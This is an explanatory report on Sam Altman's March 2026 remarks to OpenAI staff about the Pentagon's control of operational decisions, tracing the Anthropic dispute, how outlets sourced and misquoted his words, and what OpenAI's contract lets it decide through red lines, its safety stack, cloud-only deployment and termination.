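# Sam Altman's March 2026 remarks to OpenAI staff on who makes military decisions

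## What led to the meeting of March 3, 2026?

On Tuesday, March 3, 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told employees at an all-hands meeting that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Operational decisions are choices about particular military actions, such as whether to strike, whom to target and which tools to use. Altman named two such actions, a strike on Iran and an invasion of Venezuela. He told staff who might like one and dislike the other, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a source familiar with the meeting whom ABC News quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

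Four days before the meeting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The announcement came within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude. The government and Anthropic had disagreed over whether a company that sells AI to the military may limit how the military uses it.

### The 2025 contracts and the "any lawful use" memo

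OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract in June 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it was worth up to $200 million, for prototype AI to serve both back-office functions and frontline warfighting, and that the Pentagon had initially committed just under $2 million. A month later the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The $200 million that press accounts later described as at stake for Anthropic was therefore the most it could earn, not a guaranteed amount.

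The four awards had the same ceiling, but Anthropic started ahead of the other companies. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California's August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Anthropic had written a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for its ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not shut down or alter a model that the Pentagon had already deployed.

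In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

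Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then turned the negotiating demand into general policy. On January 9, 2026, he sent senior leaders a memo setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The instruction covered all suppliers, so any company that wanted a new Pentagon contract, including OpenAI, would face the same demand.

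The Pentagon's position was in line with ordinary contracting practice. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) that contractors do not usually tell the Pentagon how it may use their products, because the two sides would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract. He added that AI is new and largely untested, which was roughly Anthropic's argument.

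### The raid in Venezuela

On January 3, six days before Hegseth's memo, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in a raid that included bombing in the capital, Caracas. Altman was referring to this raid when he mentioned the "Venezuela invasion". No Americans died in the raid. Venezuela's defence ministry put the death toll at 83, according to the Guardian report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

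In mid-February the Wall Street Journal, in a story republished by To Vima (2026), reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company with extensive Pentagon contracts. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the active operation as well as in preparation for it. Axios could not yet say whether that use was tied to the Palantir partnership. Neither outlet established what Claude did. Axios noted that the military had earlier used it to analyze satellite imagery and intelligence, so a similar role in the raid is a reasonable guess, but it is unconfirmed. The Defense Department declined to comment to the Journal. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude "was used for any specific operation, classified or otherwise."

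It is not known whether OpenAI played any part. Axios reported that it was unclear whether the military had used any other company's model, and the Journal said other AI tools might have handled unclassified tasks. By then, OpenAI had put a custom version of ChatGPT on a platform for military personnel to use for documents, reports and research, but Claude was still the only model on classified systems.

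The raid mattered to the contract talks because of a disputed conversation. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the Pentagon took the question as a hint of disapproval. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside routine technical matters. Michael later declared in court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not identify the operation in its order. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or whether Claude could do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

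### Anthropic refuses, and OpenAI starts to negotiate

By February 16 the Pentagon was openly reviewing its relationship with Anthropic. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that the country needed partners "willing to help our warfighters win in any fight." On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger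 to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. Amodei pointed out this contradiction at the time, and the court later held it against the government.

The Pentagon also could not drop Claude without a replacement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that xAI had recently signed a contract for classified work, that it was unclear whether its model could fully replace Claude, and that Pentagon officials were speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google.

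On Thursday, February 26, Amodei published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which he refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved. On surveillance, he objected to the law itself, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance he feared. He also wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Altman would tell his staff something very similar five days later.

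The two sides agreed, at least in words, about who runs military operations, but they disagreed about whether a standing ban on a category of use interferes with running them. Amodei thought it did not. Michael wrote in an internal memo of March 2 that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them, in real time, to get an exception to one of the limits. A military official would understandably dislike that requirement, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond the usage policy.

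On Thursday evening, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo, which reporters obtained for Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. It listed OpenAI's "red lines", the uses it rules out: mass surveillance, autonomous lethal weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions with no human in the loop. Altman called the dispute an issue for the whole industry and said he hoped to calm things down. He also wanted a classified deal of his own that would "cover any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". The Pentagon was already insisting that OpenAI accept "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected and xAI had accepted. OpenAI wanted to keep strengthening its own monitoring, to have researchers with security clearances follow how the military used the models, and to keep those models on remote servers rather than on devices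 such as drones.

### Friday, February 27

In the morning Altman told CNBC that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act and that he mostly trusted Anthropic.

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Altman also used the phrase "operational decisions" at the meeting the following Tuesday.

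OpenAI held an all-hands that Friday afternoon, just after Trump's post. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reconstructed the meeting from an attendee's account and a summary. Altman told employees that an agreement was emerging but did not yet exist. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the company's name for the layered technical, policy and human controls between a model and its user, and would not force OpenAI to make a model comply if it refused a task. He also said OpenAI would choose which models to deploy and where, and would keep them in the cloud, and that the government was willing to write the red lines into the contract.

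Two officials who handle national security work at OpenAI, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, also spoke. One of them said the Pentagon and Anthropic had split partly because Amodei had offended Pentagon leaders, including with blog posts. Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders, who worried that AI-driven surveillance threatened democracy but seemed to accept that governments spy on their adversaries. Goldman's account of the meeting does not cover whether employees could object to particular military operations.

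Late that night Altman announced on X that the deal was done. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", and he asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", with limits that refer largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, said the company made the deal because the military needs strong AI and because OpenAI wanted to ease the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. OpenAI also wrote that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and did not know why Anthropic had failed to get the same deal.

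Anthropic promised on Friday to fight the designation in court. The company argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law covered only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all other business with Anthropic. Anthropic had still received no formal notice when Altman spoke to his staff on March 3. Hegseth's letter was dated that day but arrived on March 4. That morning, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him they were "very close".

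On August 27, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the actions of February 27 and March 3 were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the government on a parallel designation under a different law, saying the Pentagon may go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

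### Iran, and Altman's post of March 2

On Saturday, February 28, hours after OpenAI's announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The United States called the operation Epic Fury, and it is the "Iran strike" Altman would mention.

Reports soon followed that the military had used Claude there too. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that US Central Command had used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Washington Post went further, reporting that Claude was generating proposed targets through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform on classified networks, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). Much of this reporting rests on unnamed sources, and "target identification" could cover anything from sorting images to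 drafting a list of places to bomb. Anthropic did not comment on the reports, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to, "citing operational security".

Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so the military could keep using it without breaking his order, though some headlines said this use defied his ban. OpenAI had reached its own classified deal only hours before the bombing began. Reporters had traced a competitor's AI model, not OpenAI's, to both of the operations Altman picked as examples.

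The weekend went badly for OpenAI. Employees had signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store as some users appeared to switch in protest. On Monday, March 2, Altman posted on X a memo he had written to staff. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quoted him as writing that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday. "We were genuinely trying to de-escalate things," he wrote, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy." He regretted the haste and how it looked, but he did not call the deal itself a mistake, and he kept it, with new language against domestic surveillance of Americans. At the all-hands on March 3, he discussed Iran and Venezuela.

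## What did Altman say, and how do we know?

Altman spoke to OpenAI's employees in private, and no full transcript of the meeting is public. The public record consists of about ten quoted sentences and fragments, plus paraphrases, in reports by CNBC, Bloomberg, CNN, ABC News and the Wall Street Journal. Other outlets rewrote those reports, and some changed Altman's words or attributed them to the wrong occasion.

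### The two central quotations

"Maybe you think the Iran strike was good," Altman told the staff, "and the Venezuela invasion was bad." He then said, "You don't get to weigh in on that." CNBC took these words from a partial transcript, according to International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. ABC News got the same words from its own source.

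Bloomberg printed the longest version of the other Altman quotation, "You do not get to make operational decisions," in a report that NDTV republished as *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. ABC News quoted only the last five words and supplied the subject itself, "the company". Bloomberg did not print the lines about Iran and Venezuela.

Nobody has reported which of the two quotations came first, or what Altman said between them. Bloomberg described the meeting as his first chance to take questions from employees since the deal, so he may have been answering someone, but no outlet has reported the question. Without it, readers can't tell whether he was replying sharply to an employee who had just criticized the bombing of Iran or giving a prepared statement of company policy.

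When Altman used Iran as an example, the war had already started. The deal came before the first strikes, but the meeting came three days after them. Anyone who confuses the two dates will think he was talking about a hypothetical war.

### What each outlet had

CNBC had the best material, a partial transcript and an unnamed source. International Business Times UK wrote that CNBC "obtained" the transcript, while Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) reports only that CNBC saw one. International Business Times UK also wrote that the source attended the meeting. The Times of India's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes it clear to employees at Townhall* calls the source only "a person familiar with the matter", which could also mean someone who heard about the meeting afterwards.

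Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked for anonymity because the details were private. Gold's CNN article, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, cited a source familiar with the meeting, and ABC News described its source the same way. The outlets may have relied on the same person or on different people.

The Journal quoted Altman on several subjects. Reuters's *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says* (Sultan and Kalia, 2026) and Gizmodo's *Altman Reportedly Tells Staff OpenAI Wants Another Classified Contract* both describe the Journal's story, but neither explains where the Journal got the quotations. Gizmodo did write that multiple outlets "got a peek at transcripts", and then discussed the Journal and CNBC.

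| Outlet | What it had | What it quoted | What it only paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, via International Business Times UK | A partial transcript and an unnamed source | The Iran and Venezuela lines; remarks on xAI and the safety stack | The Pentagon wants OpenAI's technical input; OpenAI builds its own safety stack; Hegseth makes operational decisions |
| Bloomberg, via NDTV | One person familiar with the matter | "You do not get to make operational decisions" | The Pentagon does not want OpenAI's opinions on military actions; Altman wants Anthropic's designation dropped |
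| CNN, via Gold | A source familiar with the meeting | "Mistake"; the safety stack remark | OpenAI can't weigh in on individual use cases; Altman wants Anthropic's designation dropped |
| ABC News, via The Pulse of NH | A source familiar with the meeting | The Iran and Venezuela lines; "get to make operational decisions" | The limit on operational decisions applies to the company |
| Wall Street Journal, via Sultan and Kalia and Gizmodo | Possibly a transcript | "Complex, but right decision"; "painful"; "not united with the field"; the NATO remark | Altman seemed to regret how OpenAI had looked |

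The quotations are probably accurate. CNBC and ABC News printed the Iran and Venezuela lines in identical words, and people rarely repeat two sentences exactly from memory. ABC's source may have had a transcript or recording, or may have just confirmed what CNBC had already published.

CNN's report is better evidence because it seems to include more of one remark than CNBC published. Both outlets quoted Altman hoping the government would work with OpenAI even if the company's safety stack "annoys them". The sentence ends there in retellings of CNBC's story, but CNN's version continues with "or put some limits or something else", which sounds unscripted.

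The five outlets may not be independent sources. If they all worked from one transcript, they would all have repeated any mistake in it. Either way, the paraphrases are weaker evidence than the quotations because they depend on what an anonymous person understood Altman to mean.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. A spokesperson referred CNN to Altman's public statements. Neither response confirmed the quotations, and neither disputed them.

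### Did Altman say that Hegseth decides?

Altman probably told staff, in some form, that operational decisions lie with Hegseth, but no outlet has quoted his full statement. Newser attributes it to "a source" and does not put it in quotation marks. International Business Times UK quotes only the words "operational decisions" and paraphrases the rest. According to both International Business Times UK and The Blaze's *Sam Altman says NSA can't use OpenAI* (2026), Altman was passing on what the Pentagon had told him. Someone who knew about the staff meeting then told CNBC.

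Some retellings make the statement firmer. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Altman "clearly" stated that final operational control will lie with Hegseth, but it gives no quotation or source for this.

In Bloomberg's paraphrase of its source's account, Altman also said the Defense Department had "made clear" what kind of input it wanted. This suggests he was at least partly telling employees what terms the customer had set. He had accepted those terms, but describing them doesn't mean he was arguing that they were right.

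Hegseth's name comes from an anonymous person's summary of Altman's remarks, and that person might have used "Hegseth" as shorthand for "the Pentagon". Altman may have been deferring to Hegseth personally, days after Hegseth had announced the designation of Anthropic, and not to the military or the elected government, but the summary isn't enough to establish that.

### Who is "you"?

Bloomberg, CNN and ABC News all took Altman to be describing a limit on OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon does not want "the company" to express opinions on military actions. Gold reported that OpenAI can't weigh in. ABC News titled its video report *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026).

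Many headline writers presented Altman's remarks as a limit on employees. The Blaze wrote that Altman "tells staff they don't have a say in military actions", and International Business Times UK used the same framing in its title, *OpenAI Boss Sam Altman Warns Employees*. Some writers described the limit as applying to employees in one place and to the company in another, without remarking on the difference. The Times of India summarized Altman as saying that employees have no say in military operations, then opened its story with "the company simply does not get a vote."

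Altman's wording supports reading "you" as OpenAI's employees. He was speaking to employees, and the "you" who might like the Iran strike and dislike the Venezuela invasion has to be a person with political opinions. It would be odd for the word to change its meaning in the next sentence, where "you" don't get to weigh in. Some employees had also been criticizing the deal in public, which fits this reading.

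The evidence for the company reading is what the sources told reporters. Bloomberg and CNN both reported a limit on OpenAI, and their sources presumably knew more of the conversation than was published. The other accounts also fit this reading. If Altman had meant only that rank-and-file staff have no say, he would have implied that executives do, but CNBC's source understood him to say that operational decisions belong to Hegseth, which leaves no role for Altman either.

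The two can be reconciled, because Altman may have been voicing the Pentagon's message to OpenAI: you can tell us how the model works, but you don't get to make operational decisions. "You" would then mean the company, even though he was speaking to its employees. This is a guess, but it closely matches Bloomberg's paraphrase. It would also explain why people who knew about the meeting understood the remark as a limit on the company, while people who read the quotation without context took it as a rebuke to staff.

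The reading that Altman meant the company is better supported. It still covers employees, since a company with no say over a strike can't give its engineers a say. But it doesn't support the harsher idea that Altman told his staff to keep quiet. None of the five outlets reported that he forbade employees to discuss the war or object to the contract.

### Having no decision and having no welcome opinion

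The two central quotations rule out different things. One is making operational decisions, such as ordering a strike or calling one off. Nearly every company that sells to an army lacks that power, and few people at OpenAI can have expected otherwise. The other is to "weigh in," which only means offering an opinion and requires no power to decide. Telling a supplier not to do even that is a much stronger demand.

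Bloomberg's source described that demand as a preference, saying the Pentagon "does not want" OpenAI to say whether certain military actions were good or bad ideas. Bloomberg reported no rule against doing so and no penalty for it. Still, OpenAI had reason to take the preference seriously, given the Pentagon's reported reaction to Anthropic's alleged question about the Maduro raid. NDTV reported that Altman suggested a desire to make such calls may have contributed to the tension between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

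The Pentagon did want OpenAI's technical advice. CNBC's source said the Pentagon was interested in where the models would be a good fit, and Bloomberg's source said it would listen to the company's expertise about "the technology's applications".

That kind of advice is sometimes hard to separate from an opinion on an operation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that officers plan to use a model to sort possible targets for a particular strike, and thinks it makes too many mistakes for the job. On Bloomberg's account, the Pentagon would want to hear this objection because it is technical. But on CNN's account, OpenAI can't weigh in on "individual use cases", and sorting targets for one strike is an individual use case.

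Gold's example of the phrase is the question of which military operations are good or bad, so Altman may have meant only moral or political judgments. In that case, the engineer could speak up about the error rate but not about whether the strike was a good idea. Bloomberg's narrower wording supports this interpretation. Neither outlet quoted Altman on this point, so we don't know exactly which judgments he meant.

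### What else he said

Altman defended the deal but admitted that he had handled it badly. The Journal quoted him as calling it "a complex, but right decision" with "extremely difficult brand consequences" and bad publicity in the short term. CNN's source said he repeated that rushing it out was a "mistake". The Journal also reported that he called the episode "painful", and Gizmodo read the Journal's report as suggesting that he regretted looking "not united with the field".

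Altman told employees that he was still urging the government to drop Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation. This is one of the better-supported paraphrases from the meeting because both Bloomberg and CNN reported it. It is also consistent with what OpenAI had said publicly.

According to the Journal, Altman also said OpenAI was looking at a contract to deploy on all "classified networks" of NATO, the military alliance of 32 countries. A company spokeswoman later told the Journal that he had misspoken and that the opportunity was for NATO's "unclassified networks". A person familiar with the matter also told Reuters that the networks were unclassified, as Sultan and Kalia reported. NATO did not immediately respond to Reuters.

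The difference is large. Organizations do much of their ordinary office work on unclassified networks. Classified networks hold secret information, and access to them had made the Pentagon agreement controversial. OpenAI was also only considering a contract.

Some news coverage did not reflect the correction. Gizmodo put "another classified contract" in its headline and said it had asked OpenAI for clarification. The Times of India wrote that the move would make OpenAI a "foundational AI provider for the Western military alliance". By saying that Altman misspoke, the spokeswoman confirmed that he had raised NATO. OpenAI gave no such confirmation of his remarks about Iran and Venezuela.

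### Misquotations in circulation

The most common error is to report that Altman said "opportunistic and sloppy" at the all-hands, when the phrase comes from his post of March 2. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* makes this error, as does The Times of India, which credits the Journal. The phrase was already public before the meeting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) quoted it from X in a story timed at 2:58 a.m. UTC on March 3, when it was still Monday evening in San Francisco. CNN, ABC News and International Business Times UK also trace it to a post.

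He may have repeated the phrase on Tuesday. CNN's source said he repeated the underlying point, that the rush was a mistake. But The Times of India's report isn't enough to establish that he used the phrase at the meeting, because it misdated the X post to the weekend, and the Reuters and Gizmodo accounts of the Journal's story don't include the phrase.

The mix-up is understandable because the post was a copy of a memo to staff. Altman had told employees that the deal looked sloppy, but in writing and a day before the meeting. The copy of the post that International Business Times UK embedded also shows the date of the meeting, March 3, probably because of the time difference.

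Other changes made Altman sound harsher. Jordan News' *OpenAI CEO* quotes him as telling staff, "You don't have the right to voice an opinion on that." This looks like "You don't get to weigh in on that" translated into another language and back, which turned a remark about influence into one about the right to speak. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI employees "have nothing to say about military operations", and credits Bloomberg and CNBC. Bloomberg's report contains no such sentence, and neither do the other retellings of CNBC's. It is probably a paraphrase that someone put in quotation marks.

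International Business Times UK, which otherwise follows much of CNBC's reporting, wrote that OpenAI "no longer has the authority" to make operational decisions. Nothing Altman is known to have said implies that OpenAI ever had that authority. The outlet also attributed the news to "internal memos", although its article describes a meeting.

Newser also misapplied a phrase from Altman's post announcing the deal. It reported that Altman insisted OpenAI maintains "a deep respect for safety", but in the post he used those words to praise the Pentagon.

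Tom's Guide made two further mistakes. It credits the Iran and Venezuela lines to Bloomberg, which did not print them. It also reports that Altman told staff at the March 3 meeting that the government could not force a model to perform a task it refuses. Goldman had already reported that assurance on February 27, from the earlier all-hands, and none of the five outlets placed it in the later one. Tom's Guide seems to have merged the two meetings. The date matters because on February 27 Altman was describing an agreement that did not yet exist. If he had repeated the assurance on March 3, he would have been telling employees what to expect from a deal OpenAI had already made.

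## What could OpenAI still decide under its contract?

OpenAI said its contract let it decide which model military planners get, what the model refuses to do and which computers it runs on. These are decisions about the product, while ordering a strike is an operational decision. Altman's statement to staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," is therefore compatible with OpenAI keeping control over much of the product, at least on paper.

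Control over the product and control over operations overlap. If a model refuses to rank targets, officers must rank them some other way, so a choice about the product changes the operation, at least by slowing it down. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations when the company was asking for limits on its product.

The full contract isn't public. OpenAI published a few paragraphs on February 28 and two more clauses on March 2. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters sent only links to Altman's earlier statements. In September the outlet published contract papers it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. Readers can check only some of OpenAI's claims against the published wording.

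### The red lines and the clauses behind them

OpenAI announced unqualified red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The clauses it published are narrower. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", then exclude certain uses, each by reference to existing law or Pentagon policy.

Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions also covers only decisions that already need a human's approval. On surveillance, the February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves open how much constrained monitoring the Pentagon may do. It also ruled out use in domestic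 law enforcement, except where the law permits the military to take part.

OpenAI said that loosening the surveillance and weapons laws later would not widen what the Pentagon may do under the contract, because the contract refers to those laws "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, which ties the testing requirement to that version. But the phrase "Department policy" has no date. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, wrote that the public can't assess how the limit on later changes works without the full agreement.

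OpenAI has kept describing the limits without their qualifications. Its spokesperson Nate Evans listed all three red lines this way in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) and said the signed agreement reflects them. He was more likely summarizing loosely than describing stricter terms in the unpublished parts. OpenAI was trying to reassure people when it chose which clauses to publish, so it would have been odd to leave out the strongest ones.

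### The March 2 amendment

The February text protected only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left out the location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government can buy from data brokers. Amodei had objected to this kind of purchase. After a weekend of criticism, Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, and asked to rework the contract.

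Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Naming purchased data was an improvement, but the second clause is oddly phrased because it records the Pentagon's understanding instead of simply prohibiting the conduct.

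Sources told Axios that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it. Altman may therefore have been defending an unsigned amendment when he spoke to staff on March 3.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services, but neither of the two published clauses contains this exclusion. According to OpenAI's web page, serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The Pentagon and its suppliers modify contracts all the time, so Altman's condition is much easier to meet.

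### The safety stack and the refusal assurance

The safety stack may be OpenAI's strongest power because it can stop a use before it happens. OpenAI said it has "full discretion" over the stack, runs it itself and can keep updating its classifiers, the automated filters for prohibited requests or answers. It said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, and that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off". Anthropic had no comparable view of what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

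Goldman reported a stronger assurance from the February 27 all-hands, that the government would not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal. That would be a large concession from the Pentagon, whose leader had just ordered it to avoid models with such constraints. None of the clauses OpenAI later published contains this promise, though "full discretion" over the safety stack may have the same effect, depending on the unpublished text.

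Even if the promise is in the contract, it protects only the refusal. A military planner whose request is refused can reword it, give the job to a human analyst or try a competitor's model. Altman acknowledged the last option on March 3, when he told staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want." Tillipman took Altman's remark about a safety stack that "annoys them" to mean that the government tolerates the stack but is not bound by it.

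### Cloud-only deployment

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contract limits deployment to "cloud networks", which keeps OpenAI's models off drones and other "edge" devices. OpenAI argued that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board.

The argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep flying and choosing targets after it loses its connection. It has little bearing on the rest of targeting, which people mostly do at desks. Claude reportedly proposed targets in Iran without being installed on any aircraft. An OpenAI model could do the same work from a server without breaching the cloud-only rule.

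### OpenAI's people inside the Pentagon

OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, that phrase usually means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Nothing OpenAI published gives its researchers that power. They might review a sample of requests, advise on the filters or only receive reports.

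A contract document dated February 27, obtained by The Intercept, provides for OpenAI to embed engineers who help government employees install and use the system. Their main job is therefore to make the product work. The Pentagon may send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The document also has a "System Oversight" section, which could show what OpenAI's people may inspect or stop, but the government redacted all of its text. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so OpenAI's oversight terms may not be unusual.

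OpenAI also has a formal way to advise the Pentagon. Under the 2025 prototype agreements, the four AI companies give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own products. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions. This is close to the technical input that Altman told staff the Pentagon wanted. An engineer who warns that a model misreads satellite images, for example, could change how officers use it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the arrangement, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of what they sell.

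### Termination, and who interprets "lawful"

As a last resort, OpenAI could end the agreement. The company wrote that, "as with any contract", it could pull out if the Pentagon broke the terms, but that it did not expect this to happen. Since the contract allows all lawful purposes, whether there has been a violation, and so whether OpenAI can terminate, will often depend on what the law permits.

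Tillipman's main criticism is that the Pentagon interprets and applies the laws and policies that define the limits OpenAI accepted. She called the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Anthropic had wanted prohibitions it could enforce written into the contract itself. Even if OpenAI and the Pentagon agree today on what the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, requires of a surveillance program, government lawyers could later change their reading. The Pentagon could then act on the new reading immediately, while OpenAI's objection would go into a dispute that could take months or years.

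How that dispute would proceed depends on the type of contract. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim compensation later. The Pentagon often buys prototypes under a more flexible Other Transaction agreement, which gives the company only the termination rights and dispute procedures it negotiated. OpenAI never said which type it signed. The Intercept's papers suggest that the classified deployment grew out of the 2025 prototype deal, and Anthropic's award in the same program was an Other Transaction agreement, so OpenAI's probably is too. In either case, "as with any contract" is too simple, because a government supplier can't assume that it has the exit rights of an ordinary business.

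Terminating the contract is also a poor way to prevent a use OpenAI objects to, because the Pentagon would already have done it by then. The Pentagon also might not let OpenAI leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it before they had a replacement.

This makes the safety stack more important, since a filter can act immediately. But Tillipman asks what happens if the filter blocks something lawful. The Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the stack. The published permission doesn't settle the dispute, because it requires use to be consistent with both "operational requirements", which favors the Pentagon, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might favor OpenAI.

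Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo indicates how the Pentagon would answer, because it told officials to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military use. A safety-trained model's refusal is such a limit. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has also drafted a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

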